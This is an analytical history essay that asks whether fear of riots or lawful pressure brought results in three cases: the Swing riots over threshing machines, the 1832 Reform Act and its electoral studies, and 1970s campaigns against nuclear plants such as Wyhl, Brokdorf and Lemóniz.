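Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, opposed this. On 24 November he urged magistrates to put down disturbances firmly and, as the Hammonds read his letter, virtually promised to protect them if they broke the law in doing so. On 8 December he wrote again, criticizing magistrates who had recommended a uniform rate of wages under intimidation. He warned that giving in to such demands would have "the most disastrous results" and added that magistrates had no general power to set wages.

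In the words the Hammonds quote, Melbourne criticises the magistrates over wages but does not mention machines. The North Walsham magistrates had advised on both, so the rebuke applied to only half of their notice. Even so, the government was plainly telling local officials to stop making concessions to crowds.

The rebuke also makes the officials' explanations harder to trust. Dr Newbolt, a clergyman and magistrate, had told a meeting in Winchester that the labourers' demand for twelve shillings a week was reasonable and that he had persuaded farmers to pay it. After Melbourne's second letter, he wrote to the Home Office that he had acted because of threats of violence and his own infirmities. Newbolt's letter was private, but he was defending himself to a minister who had just criticised magistrates like him. He may have been frightened all along, or he may have claimed fear afterwards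 because he thought it a better excuse than sympathy.

### Was a machine worth using anyway?

The main rival explanation is that labour was too cheap and plentiful for the machines to pay. Collins quotes a Northamptonshire farmer who found the flail tedious but seldom used a machine. The farmer does not mention riots, and gives as his reason that he lived "in a populous parish" where labourers had always been short of work.

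Each parish supported its poor through the poor rate, a tax on the people who occupied its land and houses, so farmers who laid men off paid part of the men's keep. An invented example shows how this affected the case for a machine. Four farms of equal size share a parish's poor rate. A machine saves its owner £25 a winter in wages, costs £5 to run, and puts men out of work who then need £24 in relief.

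If only one farmer gets a machine, he saves £25, pays £5 for the machine and £6 for his quarter of the relief, and gains £14. His three neighbours each pay £6 and gain nothing. If all four get machines, each saves £25 but pays £5 for the machine and £24 in relief, so each is £4 worse off than if nobody had one. Each farmer therefore has a reason to buy a machine, even though all four would be better off if they could agree not to.

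In a parish like this, a threat of machine-breaking helps the farmers by enforcing an agreement that they could not enforce themselves, much as frame-breaking did for the better-paying hosiers in Nottingham. This may be partly why some owners gave up their machines so readily. Cheap labour and fear are therefore not really alternative explanations, since without the threat one of the four farmers would probably break the agreement.

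Threshing machines were often most at risk in the parishes with the most idle labour, so it is hard to separate the effect of fear from the effect of idle labour by comparing parishes. Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where labourers who lost threshing work had fewer other jobs available. They treat this result as suggestive only.

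The timing is more helpful, because fear of the crowds can explain why farmers stopped using their machines so suddenly and cheap labour cannot. Farmers who were running machines in October 1830 had put them away by December, and the number of spare labourers cannot have changed much in a few weeks. Many farmers had also just agreed to pay higher wages, which should have made a machine more attractive.

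Plentiful labour is a much better explanation of why so many threshing machines did not start again. According to Collins, the faster spread of machines after 1835 closely followed a growing demand for farm labour. After 1850, the most important factor was the departure of labourers from the countryside. If fear alone had kept the machines away, they should have come back as memories of the riots faded, whether or not farmers were short of workers.

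Collins thinks that fear, or at least caution, lasted. He writes that employers were still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s and beyond. Many at first used machines only for wheat and kept the flail for barley, to avoid displacing too many men too quickly. But Hobsbawm and Rudé thought that barley and oats were cheaper to thresh by hand, in which case a farmer with no fear of his labourers would have done the same. An employer in the 1860s may also have wanted good relations with his men without expecting them to burn his ricks.

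### A threat that outlasted the riots

Farmers had good reason to stay afraid for at least a year or two. Griffin (2009), in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, examined protest in south-east England from the end of 1830 to 1833 and found nearly eleven times as many fires as Hobsbawm and Rudé had listed for the first year. Some of the fires targeted people who used machines. Machine-breakers had targeted a farmer called Harvey, at Barham in Kent, in October 1830. In July 1831 a small group destroyed one of his threshing machines, and a month later, after the arrest of a suspect, someone burned a large stack of his wheat. That August, 25 to 30 people destroyed two machines on Romney Marsh, although soldiers had been waiting nearby for several days.

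As with the Luddites, obeying the rioters did not guarantee safety. A farmer named Godwin, at Fareham in Hampshire, lost property to arson in February 1831, although he had stopped using his threshing machine long before.

Records for the region show only one threshing machine broken in 1832 and 1833. The hangings and transportations may have deterred labourers, or labourers may have stopped caring about machines. Griffin offers a simpler explanation, that few machines were left to attack. A farmer might have concluded from those quiet years that it was safe to use machines again, or that using them would bring back the attacks.

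In the 1834 figures, unemployment rose more in winter in parishes where threshing machines had spread before the riots, which casts some doubt on the idea that farmers everywhere had gone back to the flail. Many machines may still have been running in those parishes, or there may always have been less winter work there because they grew more wheat.

Labourers also used lawful methods in these years. The working people of Bilsington, in Kent, petitioned for a ban on threshing machines in early 1831, and others went on strike or joined political unions, which campaigned for parliamentary reform. But Parliament passed no ban, and lawful pressure is a weaker explanation than fear or cheap labour for why the machines stayed out of use.

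### Wages and the new Poor Law

The wage rises of 1830 disappeared much faster than the machines returned. On 4 December, less than a month after the riots reached their district, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex marched to the magistrates at Petworth to complain that their parish had already broken an agreement. In early 1831, farmers at Billingshurst, also in Sussex, jointly cut married men's wages to ten shillings a week and single men's to six. By November, 99 men there were out of work, many of them living on potatoes.

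The commitment problem arises here too, because a farmer could cut wages on any Saturday once the crowd had gone home, risking only a fire. To bring back a broken threshing machine, he had to pay for repairs or a new one, then keep it on his farm, where everyone knew about it. By destroying the machines, the rioters made it expensive for farmers to go back on the concession of giving them up.

Labourers understood that fear might raise wages again. At Eastry, in Kent, they debated whether a fire would frighten the farmers into paying more, and a fire followed. The morning after another fire, a Cambridgeshire parish discussed raising wages, and an official from a neighbouring parish objected that this would be "a bonus for such wickedness". He had a point, which is the standard argument against yielding to threats, but farmers who broke their promises as soon as things were quiet had also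 taught labourers that peaceful agreements were worth little.

In national politics, the labourers got little of what they had asked for, whatever effect the riots had on the 1831 election. They had wanted more generous poor relief, but in 1834 Parliament passed a new Poor Law that restricted casual relief outside the workhouse. If Parliament had mainly feared another rising, it would presumably have left their relief alone, unless it was confident that troops could put the rising down.

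Collins thinks the law may have increased winter employment, because farmers often found it cheaper to keep a man on than to support him and his family in a workhouse. In five Norfolk districts, the number of able-bodied men on relief fell by 20 percent between 1835 and 1840. That could be because more men had work, or because relief had become so unpleasant that men stopped asking for it.

The law set off a new wave of protest from 1835, often in places where people had rioted in 1830. Most farmers also did not welcome the law, but Griffin found no case in the south-east where they openly joined the labourers against it, as some farmers had done during Swing. He attributes this to farmers breaking the agreements they had made in late 1830.

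## The 1832 Reform Act: whether fear or petitions moved voters and Parliament

The Swing rioters may have done more for other people's political rights than for their own. In the spring of 1831, soon after the riots, supporters of parliamentary reform won a solid majority in the House of Commons, and the Great Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men. In a 2015 paper on the election, the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argue that the riots frightened voters into backing reform. But in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* (2019), they found that petitions and peaceful meetings did more than riots to persuade members of Parliament (MPs) to support it.

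### Parliament before reform

The rules for electing the Commons had hardly changed in nearly two hundred years. England had 489 MPs and 244 constituencies, many of them small market towns, while Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no MPs of their own. The sea had washed away most of the medieval port of Dunwich, but its remaining voters, about 33 of them, still chose two MPs. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote, and they had to vote in public. In many places a patron, usually a large landowner, in effect picked the MP.

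The Tories, who had governed for over twenty years, opposed reform. The leaders of the Whigs, the other main party, wanted to give seats to the industrial towns and votes to respectable property owners. In November 1830, at the height of the riots, the Duke of Wellington's Tory government fell and Earl Grey, a Whig, became prime minister. Grey told the House of Lords that he meant to prevent a revolution by "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

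Grey had an obvious reason to tell nervous aristocrats that reform would protect against revolution. He had also pushed for reform in the 1820s, before the Swing riots, so they cannot have given him the idea.

His bill could have failed at several points:

- On 22 March 1831, the Commons approved it in principle by 302 votes to 301. Grey did not think he could get it through the Lords on a majority of one, and he asked the king for an election.
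- Between April and June 1831, voters gave the reformers the majority they needed.
- On 8 October 1831, the Lords rejected the bill, and riots followed in several towns.
- In May 1832, the Lords obstructed a revised bill and Grey resigned. After more unrest, the king brought him back and promised to create enough new lords to pass it. The Lords gave way, and the bill became law on 7 June.

### Voters who lived near the riots

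The 1831 election was close to a referendum on the bill. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted how many were within 10 kilometres of each English constituency, which averaged 9.4. They then checked whether places with more riots nearby had moved further towards the reformers (the Whigs and a handful of Radicals). They allowed for how each place had voted in 1826, how its MPs had voted on an earlier reform proposal, the power of local patrons and economic differences.

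Each extra riot nearby went with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of a constituency's seats. So in a place with 12 riots nearby, their share would be higher than in a place with one riot by

0.47 × (12 − 1) ≈ 5.2 points

Across England, the reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, a gain of 13.7 points. Aidt and Franck write that their simple estimate explains about half of this gain, which seems too high. The 5.2-point gap between a badly affected place and one that was almost untouched equals only 38 percent of the gain. The average of 9.4 riots would account for about 4.4 points, or roughly a third.

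Their other methods gave larger effects. When they matched constituencies that had several riots nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the riots appeared to add about 14 points in the affected places. They estimate that this explains about three quarters of the national rise.

Aidt and Franck also wanted to rule out the possibility that riots had broken out in places that already leaned one way for reasons nobody recorded. Labourers heard about the riots from travellers, so the unrest spread outwards from Kent along the main roads. Aidt and Franck therefore worked out how many days it would take to walk from Sevenoaks to each constituency. They chose Sevenoaks because their list of riots begins with three disturbances there on 3 August 1830, three weeks before the first attack on a threshing machine.

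Each extra day's walk from Sevenoaks meant about one fewer riot and a 2.6-point lower share for the reformers. If distance affected the election only through the riots, each riot added about 2.5 points to the reformers' share, five times the simple estimate.

The estimate of 2.5 points per riot is probably too high. It implies that the average of 9.4 riots added about 24 points, so without the riots the reformers would have lost a lot of ground in an election about their own popular bill. Places far from Sevenoaks also tend to be far from London and much else in the south-east. Aidt and Franck adjusted for links to London, access to markets and the type of farming. But when they also added latitude and longitude, walking distance from Sevenoaks no longer predicted riots within 10 kilometres well enough to give a dependable figure, though it did better for riots within 30 kilometres.

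The 1830 election serves as a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, because it took place before most of the riots. If the places that later had riots had already been drifting towards the Whigs, reformers should have done unusually well there in 1830, but they did not. This makes long-standing differences between places an unlikely explanation, though it cannot rule out something else that changed in the same areas over the winter.

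Aidt and Franck think Parliament would surely have changed its rules eventually without the riots, but not in 1832.

### MPs and their petitions

The vote of March 1831 was so close that a single MP could have defeated the bill by changing sides. Most English MPs followed their party, but 37 Tories voted for the bill and eight Whigs voted against it. Aidt and Franck examined what set the supporters apart after accounting for party. They used newspaper reports to estimate how many people had joined protests in each county since 1828, and counted the petitions for and against reform from each constituency.

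The Swing riots had no detectable effect on how MPs from the affected counties voted. Urban violence did have an effect, at least when Aidt and Franck considered it by itself. An extra 10,000 participants in a county was associated with a 24 percentage point higher chance that its MPs supported the bill, compared with 2.5 points for peaceful meetings and demonstrations about reform. Petitions for reform also made an MP more likely to vote for the bill.

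When they put all of these into one calculation, petitions and peaceful agitation still predicted how MPs voted, but neither kind of violence did. This is their main reason for thinking that lawful pressure mattered more. The evidence is reasonable but not decisive, because some of the measures rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish. When each measure is considered separately, a shift from a fairly quiet county to a fairly violent one would have won over about as many MPs as a similar increase in petitions.

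Some MPs also had selfish reasons to support the bill. It raised the number of English county seats from 80 to 144, and county MPs were 27 percentage points more likely to vote for it than other MPs.

### Why voters and MPs could react differently

The two findings are compatible because the riots were much closer to the voters than to most MPs. A voter in a Hampshire market town might know a farmer whose ricks had burned. Most MPs did not live in the places they represented, and many spent the winter in London, where they read about the riots in the same newspapers as everyone else. A petition from an MP's own constituency was harder to ignore. The election results fit this explanation, since riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect on how a constituency voted.

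Both studies compare places, so neither can detect the effect of a fear that everyone shared. If the riots alarmed all MPs equally, that alarm would not make MPs from Kent vote differently from those from Yorkshire. Neither study can show whether fear led Grey's cabinet to write the bill.

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, are more doubtful that fear of revolution led to reform. They found that from 1750 until the reform crisis, talk of parliamentary reform in newspapers did not increase with talk of riots. Unrest may have helped only once a government that already wanted reform was in power.

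They also looked for signs of fear among the 86 MPs for English counties, who were prominent local landowners and had to deal with the riots in person. Biographers describe only five of them as both seeing a revolutionary threat and supporting reform, and MPs from counties with more riots were no more likely to see one. Constituencies near riots did not send more petitions for reform either, which suggests that the petitions did not just reflect fear of local riots.

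Fear and lawful pressure are hardest to separate in May 1832, which neither of the studies by Aidt and Franck covers. Some organised campaigners supported the unrest after Grey resigned, including the Birmingham Political Union, a largely middle-class group that also held peaceful mass meetings. The king may have recalled Grey because he feared an uprising. He may also have seen that no Tory could govern for long with the Commons that voters had elected the year before.

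### What bond prices can show

Dasgupta and Ziblatt tried to measure fear without relying on what politicians said in *How Did Britain Democratize* (2015). They studied the price of consols, government bonds that paid £3 a year forever on a face value of £100. When investors doubt that a government will keep paying, they offer less for its bonds, which raises the yield (the yearly payment divided by the price).

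Before the crisis, consols yielded about 3.25 percent, which means that a bond cost about £92. At the height of the crisis they yielded 3.9 percent and cost about £77. If the whole fall came from fear that the government would stop paying altogether, investors put the chance of that at about

1 − 3.25 / 3.9 ≈ 0.17

or one in six. Yields rose after the revolution in Paris in July 1830 and again as the Swing riots spread. They fell when the election results came in the following May, and they were back to normal after the Act passed. Dasgupta and Ziblatt blame the high yields on deadlock in Parliament as well as on unrest.

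Even if investors were afraid, reform was not necessarily the only way to calm them. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that yields also fell after the government defeated the Chartists, who campaigned for a wider vote in 1842 and 1848. Investors seem to have welcomed order whether it came from concession or repression. They did not always welcome reform, either. Dasgupta and Ziblatt later studied 26 countries and found that yields rose on average after major extensions of the vote, according to Broadstreet's *How Did Democracy Emerge*.

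Cox and Saiegh (2021), in *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*, doubt that investors saw a serious threat of revolution in Britain. British and French bonds tended to rise and fall together, and France had just had a real revolution. After allowing for these links, they found that consols behaved no more strangely during the reform crisis than at other times. They also found that prices became more volatile around elections and changes of government, but not around riots or votes on the bill. This is a strong objection, since investors may sell simply because they don't know who will be in office next month.

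Their argument about land is weaker. They point out that land gained value in 1830 and 1831, when its owners should have been terrified of losing it. But they estimated land values from rents, and a nervous buyer could offer less for an estate even if its tenants were paying as much as before.

Bond prices reflect what investors feared, so they can't show whether voters in country towns or MPs shared that fear, or whether it decided how they voted.

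### Who got the vote

According to *The 1832 Reform Act* (Salmon, 2025), the Act added about 314,000 voters across the United Kingdom and raised the share of adult men who could vote from about 11 to 18 percent. In the towns, it gave the vote to male householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year, and in the counties to several groups of better-off tenants. These property rules excluded most working men, as UK Parliament notes, and the farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote. Some poorer voters lost the vote because they lived outside the borough where they had held it, which is partly why the number of voters fell in a third of the surviving boroughs.

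The Act gave the vote to middle-class men rather than to the labourers who rioted, which fits awkwardly with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that the elite give the vote to the people who might revolt. Aidt and Franck suggest that the elite feared discontented middle-class men would lead the rural and urban poor. Giving the middle class the vote would remove those leaders and isolate the labourers. If they are right, middle-class men gained the vote because of unrest in which labourers took the risks.

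### Police as well as votes

The Whigs who widened the vote also expanded the police. English landowners in both parties had long opposed professional police forces, partly because they feared a king would use them against Parliament. Cox and colleagues argue that the Whigs' reforms removed this objection. An act of 1831 gave Parliament control over all spending on civilian government, and the Reform Act weakened the hold of the Crown and its allies over elections. In 1835, another act gave towns elected councils with control over their own budgets and required them to set up police forces. In 81 towns that did so in 1836, policing made up an average of 23 percent of council spending the next year.

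If the riots had made property owners want more protection, towns near the riots should have spent more on police. Cox and colleagues compared towns where the authorities had caught at least one Swing rioter within 10 kilometres with towns where they had caught none. The first group spent about 35 percent more per person, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. Among counties that set up police forces a few years later, those with more riots did not clearly spend more.

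Cox and colleagues think that a demand for repression also helped bring the reformers to power. Wellington's government left the early riots to local magistrates and took no action until 11 November 1830, more than three months after the first disturbance. Four days later it lost a vote on royal finances and fell. County MPs were more likely to vote against the government if their counties had seen more rioters. Sir Edward Knatchbull of Kent, who led the rebel Tories, opposed parliamentary reform, so he was very unlikely to be trying to make a concession.

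Grey's government offered large rewards for catching rioters and set up special courts to try them, so voters near the riots may have backed the Whigs in 1831 out of gratitude for the crackdown. Aidt and Franck tested this and found that the Whigs did better in counties where a larger share of the sentences were harsh, but worse in those with special courts. Allowing for both made little difference to the effect of nearby riots on the Whig vote.

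Cox and colleagues also concede that police reform was not an active issue in the 1831 campaign, whereas everyone knew that a vote for a Whig was a vote for the reform bill. But the Whigs offered both the crackdown and the bill, and a frightened property owner could have wanted both, so we cannot tell from the election result alone which one he was voting for.

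## Nuclear power: whether occupations, votes or costs stopped the plants

In the 1970s, people in many countries tried to stop nuclear plants from being built. Some succeeded and others failed, so we can compare many cases, whereas Britain had only one Reform Act crisis. We would probably conclude that occupying a building site works if we knew only about Wyhl, a German village that never got its reactor, and that it is hopeless if we knew only about Creys-Malville in France.

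| Plant | Protest | Violence | Official response | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyhl, West Germany | Occupation from February to November 1975, rallies of about 30,000 | Police used water cannon and batons, some protesters threw stones | Eviction, then talks | Ten years of planning and lawsuits | State shelved it in 1983 |
| Brokdorf, West Germany | Mass demonstrations from 1976, about 50,000 people in 1981 | Serious clashes | Sealed site, ban on demonstrations | About four years' delay | Opened in 1986, closed in 2021 |
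| Kaiseraugst, Switzerland | Occupation of about eleven weeks in 1975 | Attackers destroyed the information pavilion in 1979 | Talks and further studies | 350 million francs in federal compensation | Abandoned in 1988 |
| Zwentendorf, Austria | Marches and a national campaign | Little | Referendum in November 1978 | A finished plant that never ran | 50.47 percent voted against opening it |
| Creys-Malville, France | March of 40,000 to 60,000 in July 1977 | A police grenade killed a protester, Vital Michalon | Force, with no change of policy | About 60 billion francs, by an official estimate of 1996 | Opened in 1986, closed after a change of government in 1997 |
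| Seabrook, United States | About 2,000 people occupied the site in spring 1977 | Very little | 1,414 arrests | More than $6 billion, and the main owner went bankrupt | One of two planned reactors opened, in 1990 |

Crowd size was a poor predictor of whether a plant opened. Creys-Malville and Brokdorf drew some of the biggest crowds, yet both plants opened, while Austrian opponents won with fairly modest marches and a very close vote.

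### Wyhl

Wyhl was the second choice of site, after local winegrowers defeated a plan for nearby Breisach in 1972. The public learned in July 1973 that Wyhl would get the reactor. Rohrmoser's *Performative Formen des Protests* describes how 21 citizens' groups from both banks of the Rhine then formed an alliance. They practised by opposing a lead factory that a German firm wanted to build across the river at Marckolsheim, in France. Protesters occupied that site in September 1974, and the French government banned the factory in February 1975.

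At Wyhl the groups first tried lawful methods, including a petition with about 100,000 signatures, but construction began anyway. On 18 February 1975 about 300 people from the area walked to the site and stopped every machine within an hour. Most were middle-aged winegrowers and farmers, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Police removed them two days later and arrested 54.

About 30,000 people came to a rally that Sunday. Some of them got into the site, slashed tyres and threw stones, and police hit protesters with batons. A few farmers fired blanks as a police helicopter flew over, and many people feared that the police would answer with live rounds. The commander withdrew his men instead, and about 2,000 protesters took the site back.

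The state premier, Hans Filbinger, was unwilling to concede. He warned that without the Wyhl plant the lights would start going out by the end of the decade, and he linked the protests to a terrorist kidnapping. Rohrmoser reports that a second eviction failed only because a senior police officer refused the order. His superiors transferred him as punishment, and his refusal became public 25 years later. So the government negotiated partly because it could not rely on its own police, much as French officials in 1789 could not rely on their troops.

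The courts went back and forth:

- In March 1975 a court in Freiburg lifted the order that had let construction continue during the lawsuits. The judges doubted that a pause would cause an electricity shortage.
- In October 1975 a higher court in Mannheim rejected a case brought by several local councils. The occupiers left the following month as talks began, and the talks produced a halt to construction and new expert reports.
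- In March 1977 the Freiburg court ruled the plant unlawful because it lacked protection against a burst reactor vessel.
- In 1982 the Mannheim court overruled that decision, and about 30,000 people demonstrated again.

The state now had permission to build but did not use it. At the end of 1983 Filbinger's successor, Lothar Späth, said there was no longer any hurry, because electricity use was growing slowly and France could supply some of it. DW's *40 years of German anti-nuclear action* says the activists had won by 1975, but they could still have lost during the next eight years.

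The occupation still mattered a great deal because it kept the site empty until the courts and the electricity market also weighed against the plant. Without it, the company could have spent two years building before the 1977 ruling, and a half-finished reactor would have been much harder to abandon.

### Brokdorf

The authorities at Brokdorf, on the Elbe north-west of Hamburg, seem to have learned from Wyhl. More than 20,000 people objected to the plant. In a 1976 newspaper article, translated by German History in Documents and Information, a television crew member said that officials heard local people and their experts on separate days, which made it easier to dismiss the locals as ignorant and the experts as outsiders.

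The construction permit came just after the general election of October 1976. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, the public heard about it only after the company had moved its equipment in overnight and police had blocked access. Two weeks later, about ten thousand people marched on the site. Large groups got past the barriers and fought the police, but because the site had been hardened against occupation, they could not stay.

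Judges delayed the plant more than the crowd had. In 1977 a court suspended construction, asking how it could identify the public interest when politicians contradicted one another about it. The Press reported in March 1981 that the site was still largely bare after constant lawsuits and political indecision (*50,000 protest against N-plant*).

Opponents called another demonstration for 28 February 1981, just before work was due to resume. The local authority banned meetings across about 210 square kilometres, but around 50,000 people came anyway. In 1985 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a higher court had gone too far in reinstating the full ban (*BVerfGE 69, 315*). The Constitutional Court reasoned that protest helps to give a democracy a "political early warning system". The ruling protected future demonstrators but had no effect on the reactor, which started up in October 1986,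 six months after the Chernobyl disaster.

Timing explains better than nonviolence why the protesters won at Wyhl and lost at Brokdorf. Those at Wyhl were more disciplined, but they also broke the law, and some threw stones. They got onto the site before anyone had secured it, and a court ruling against the plant then stood until 1982. At Brokdorf, work restarted in 1981, before slow growth in demand had persuaded the owners to stop.

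Kolb thinks the violence at Brokdorf hurt the nuclear industry elsewhere. It made nuclear power a national issue and split both governing parties, and West Germany issued no construction licences for nuclear plants between July 1977 and July 1982. That gap also had other causes, including a new rule that companies must show how they would deal with their waste. Parliament passed a stricter safety law in August 1976, which Kolb counts among the effects of the protests of 1975 to 1977. The law came before the fighting at Brokdorf, so of the two protests, only Wyhl could have prompted it.

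### How delay turns into cost

A company building a reactor borrows heavily for years before it sells any electricity. If a lawsuit stops the work, the lenders still expect their interest. The extra cost is

C × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1]

where C is what the company has already spent, r is the interest rate and n is the length of the delay in years. Suppose a company has spent 500 million when a court halts construction for three years. At 4 percent interest the delay costs about 62 million, and at 10 percent it costs about 166 million. The same lawsuit therefore did far more damage in the early 1980s, when interest rates were very high, than it would have done a decade earlier.

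Delay also gives a company time to find out that its forecasts were wrong. The plans behind Wyhl assumed that demand for electricity would grow by 7 percent a year, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Mass occupation of proposed Wyhl nuclear power plant site in Germany, 1974-1977*. At that rate, demand nearly doubles in ten years, whereas at 2 percent it rises by only 22 percent. A company that builds on schedule discovers such a mistake after paying for the plant, but one that has spent the decade in court can still cancel, so the protesters at Wyhl may have saved the utility a lot of money.

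Lawsuits also slowed approval indirectly, because German officials spent much longer trying to make their permits "court-proof" by considering every objection they could think of. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that nuclear electricity in Germany cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and would have cost 6.1 without the delays from court orders and changes in safety requirements. Protest does not account for the whole difference, because engineers and regulators would have tightened some of the rules anyway.

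A finance director who expects a three-year lawsuit has a reason to cancel a plant even if nobody fears a riot. Some opponents did occupy sites, and occupations also delay work, but a delay of the same length adds the same interest whether a lawsuit or an occupation causes it.

Costs and protest are compatible explanations for why plants were stopped. Falling demand made reactors less attractive everywhere, yet France completed most of its programme and ended up with more capacity than it needed. Where opponents could delay construction, companies had time to notice that demand was falling.

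### Why the same protest worked in some countries

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain these differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He asked how open each political system was to new demands and how capable each government was of carrying out the policies it chose.

The four countries fill all four combinations:

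- Sweden was open and had a capable government. Opponents could work through parties and elections, and a change of policy would actually take effect.
- The United States was open, but its government was weak at carrying out policy. Opponents could use hearings and courts to obstruct a plant more easily than they could change national policy.
- France was closed and capable. Opponents had few ways in and few ways to obstruct, so they took to confrontation and mostly lost.
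- West Germany was closed, but weak at carrying out policy. Opponents also turned to confrontation, and they could tie up a plant in the courts even when the government would not listen.

France and Germany support this fairly well. French opponents filed suits against more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and the courts dismissed or rejected nearly all of them. France had no atomic energy law, so opponents could contest little except whether officials had followed the right procedure. German judges, by contrast, could rule on whether a reactor was safe.

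The argument helps explain when a government needs to worry about crowds. A state that can carry out its policies can mostly ignore crowds, as the British state did with the Luddites. But the argument sorts only four countries into four categories, so almost any result would seem to confirm it.

Kolb tested a similar idea on 18 countries. For each one, he calculated the share of planned reactors that never opened, up to the Chernobyl accident in 1986. A country that planned ten reactors and ended up with six scored 40 percent. This measure is much better than comparing how much nuclear power countries have. Switzerland got 37 percent of its electricity from reactors and Canada only 12 percent, but the Swiss movement had stopped far more of what its government planned.

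He found that stronger movements did not have significantly better results. France had one of the strongest movements, but it stopped almost nothing, while moderate movements in Denmark, Ireland and Norway did very well. Success was associated with disagreement among politicians, hostile public opinion and, above all, acting early. Movements did best in the four countries that had not yet started using nuclear power. Openness mattered only when he excluded those four countries.

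Denmark's prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, saw polls in August 1976 that showed strong opposition to nuclear power. He declared that it needed broad public support, and the government dropped it from its energy programme. In Ireland, opponents drew about 15,000 people to a festival near the proposed plant site at Carnsore Point in 1978. The main opposition party backed away from nuclear power in May 1980, and the energy minister postponed the plant the same month. Politicians in both countries were worried about voters, whose pressure was lawful.

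Kolb's sample of eighteen countries is small, and his explanations overlap, since the countries that had not started were also smaller, more hostile to nuclear power and more divided. He counts every cancelled reactor as prevented, even if the owner ran out of money, so his figures cannot separate the effect of protest from that of cost. Openness is also hard to measure. Kitschelt put West Germany among the closed systems, while Kolb ranks it among the most open.

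### Lemóniz

The strongest evidence that violence stopped a nuclear plant comes from the Basque Country. In 1972, under the Franco dictatorship, the utility Iberduero began building two reactors at Lemóniz, about 20 kilometres from greater Bilbao. It had no municipal licence, and the land was zoned for rural use.

The opposition began as a lawful mass movement. *El abrazo del oso* (López Romo, 2025) dates its first organisation to May 1976, and more than 30,000 people marched that August. In the summer of 1977 over 150,000 marched in Bilbao, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Protesters also turned off their lights together and refused to pay their electricity bills, but Iberduero kept building.

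ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, attacked the project from June 1977. It killed five people who worked on the plant:

- Alberto Negro and Andrés Guerra, two workers, died in a bombing in March 1978, five days after another march of more than 150,000 people.
- Ángel Baños, also a worker, died in a second bombing in June 1979.
- José María Ryan, the chief engineer, died in February 1981. ETA kidnapped him, gave Iberduero a week to demolish the plant, and then murdered him.
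- Ángel Pascual, who took over from Ryan, died in May 1982, when gunmen shot him in front of his son. The son was wounded in the hand while trying to protect him.

The ten deaths include four ETA members who died in attacks on the plant or the company, and Gladys del Estal, a young protester whom a Civil Guard shot at an anti-nuclear gathering in 1979. In June 1982, a bomb at an Iberduero office also maimed a boy, Alberto Muñagorri.

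Ryan's murder stopped the work and set off a general strike against ETA, the first against the group according to Eusko Ikaskuntza, a Basque cultural society. Employees stayed away under threat for more than a year, although the plant was nearly finished. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported that Iberduero claimed to have lost over $400 million in 1981 alone. The Basque government proposed a referendum, but Madrid refused. In March 1982 the two governments and the company agreed instead to put the plant under Basque public management. ETA killed Pascual on the day the new managing body was created. Both governments said they would carry on.

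The Lemóniz plant never opened. The Socialists won the national election of October 1982 after promising to limit nuclear power, and in 1984 they stopped five reactors that were under construction, including both at Lemóniz.

Spain's nuclear programme would have been in deep trouble even without ETA. De la Torre and Rubio-Varas argue in *¿España nuclearizada?* that the moratorium was essentially a financial rescue. Spain had planned about 22,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity for 1985, cut this to 14,000 in 1979 and ended up with 7,500. The utilities had borrowed heavily in dollars, and then the peseta fell and interest rates rose. Iberduero's president said that by 1984 the industry was spending 75 of every 100 pesetas it billed on interest and debt repayments.

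Three of the five cancelled reactors were outside the Basque Country, and ETA had waged no such campaign against them. Debt therefore explains why Spain cancelled several reactors, but it doesn't explain as well why Lemóniz was among them, when one of its reactors was nearly ready and the government let other plants open. Debt also cannot explain why work there stopped in February 1981, three years before the moratorium. Fear for the lives of the staff is a much better explanation for that.

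ETA's killings probably helped keep Lemóniz shut, but they were murders of named employees by a small clandestine group, so they are weak evidence about fear of popular unrest. The mass movement did not gain from them. López Romo calls ETA's support a bear hug that suffocated the movement, and one activist, Sabino Ormazabal, told him that the argument changed from "Lemóniz, yes or no" to "ETA, yes or no". Some supporters left, while others stayed and avoided criticising the murders in public. A few said the deaths were a lesser evil than a nuclear accident, and a schoolmate told Pascual's son much the same thing days after the shooting.

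We also don't know that the lawful movement against Lemóniz would have failed. Austria's Zwentendorf plant was also finished, and voters kept it shut in a referendum without anyone dying, but Basque voters never got a referendum on Lemóniz.

### The accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The accident led to stricter safety rules around the world, which caused more delays and higher interest charges. It also hardened the Spanish Socialists' opposition to nuclear power.

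The Three Mile Island accident came too late to explain some of the best-known victories against nuclear power. Austria had voted four months earlier, Denmark had dropped its plans in 1976, and the courts had already stopped the Wyhl plant. Many American utilities also had economic reasons to cancel reactors, because they had overestimated demand. Kolb replies that protest caused some of those economic problems. This is fair, though it is hard to say how much of a cancelled reactor's cost came from its opponents and how much from the builder's own overruns.

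The occupation of Kaiseraugst delayed the Swiss nuclear plant, but the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 better explains why it was abandoned. The occupation ended in 1975, and the project survived until 1988, when politicians who had supported it gave it up. By then it had become very expensive and unpopular.

### How long the bans lasted

Several countries have recently reconsidered their opposition to nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. That August the Swiss government proposed lifting a voter-approved 2017 ban on new plants. Italy's government approved a bill in 2025 to bring back nuclear power, which voters had rejected in 1987 and 2011. Denmark, which had ruled out reactors about forty years earlier, announced a study of newer designs.

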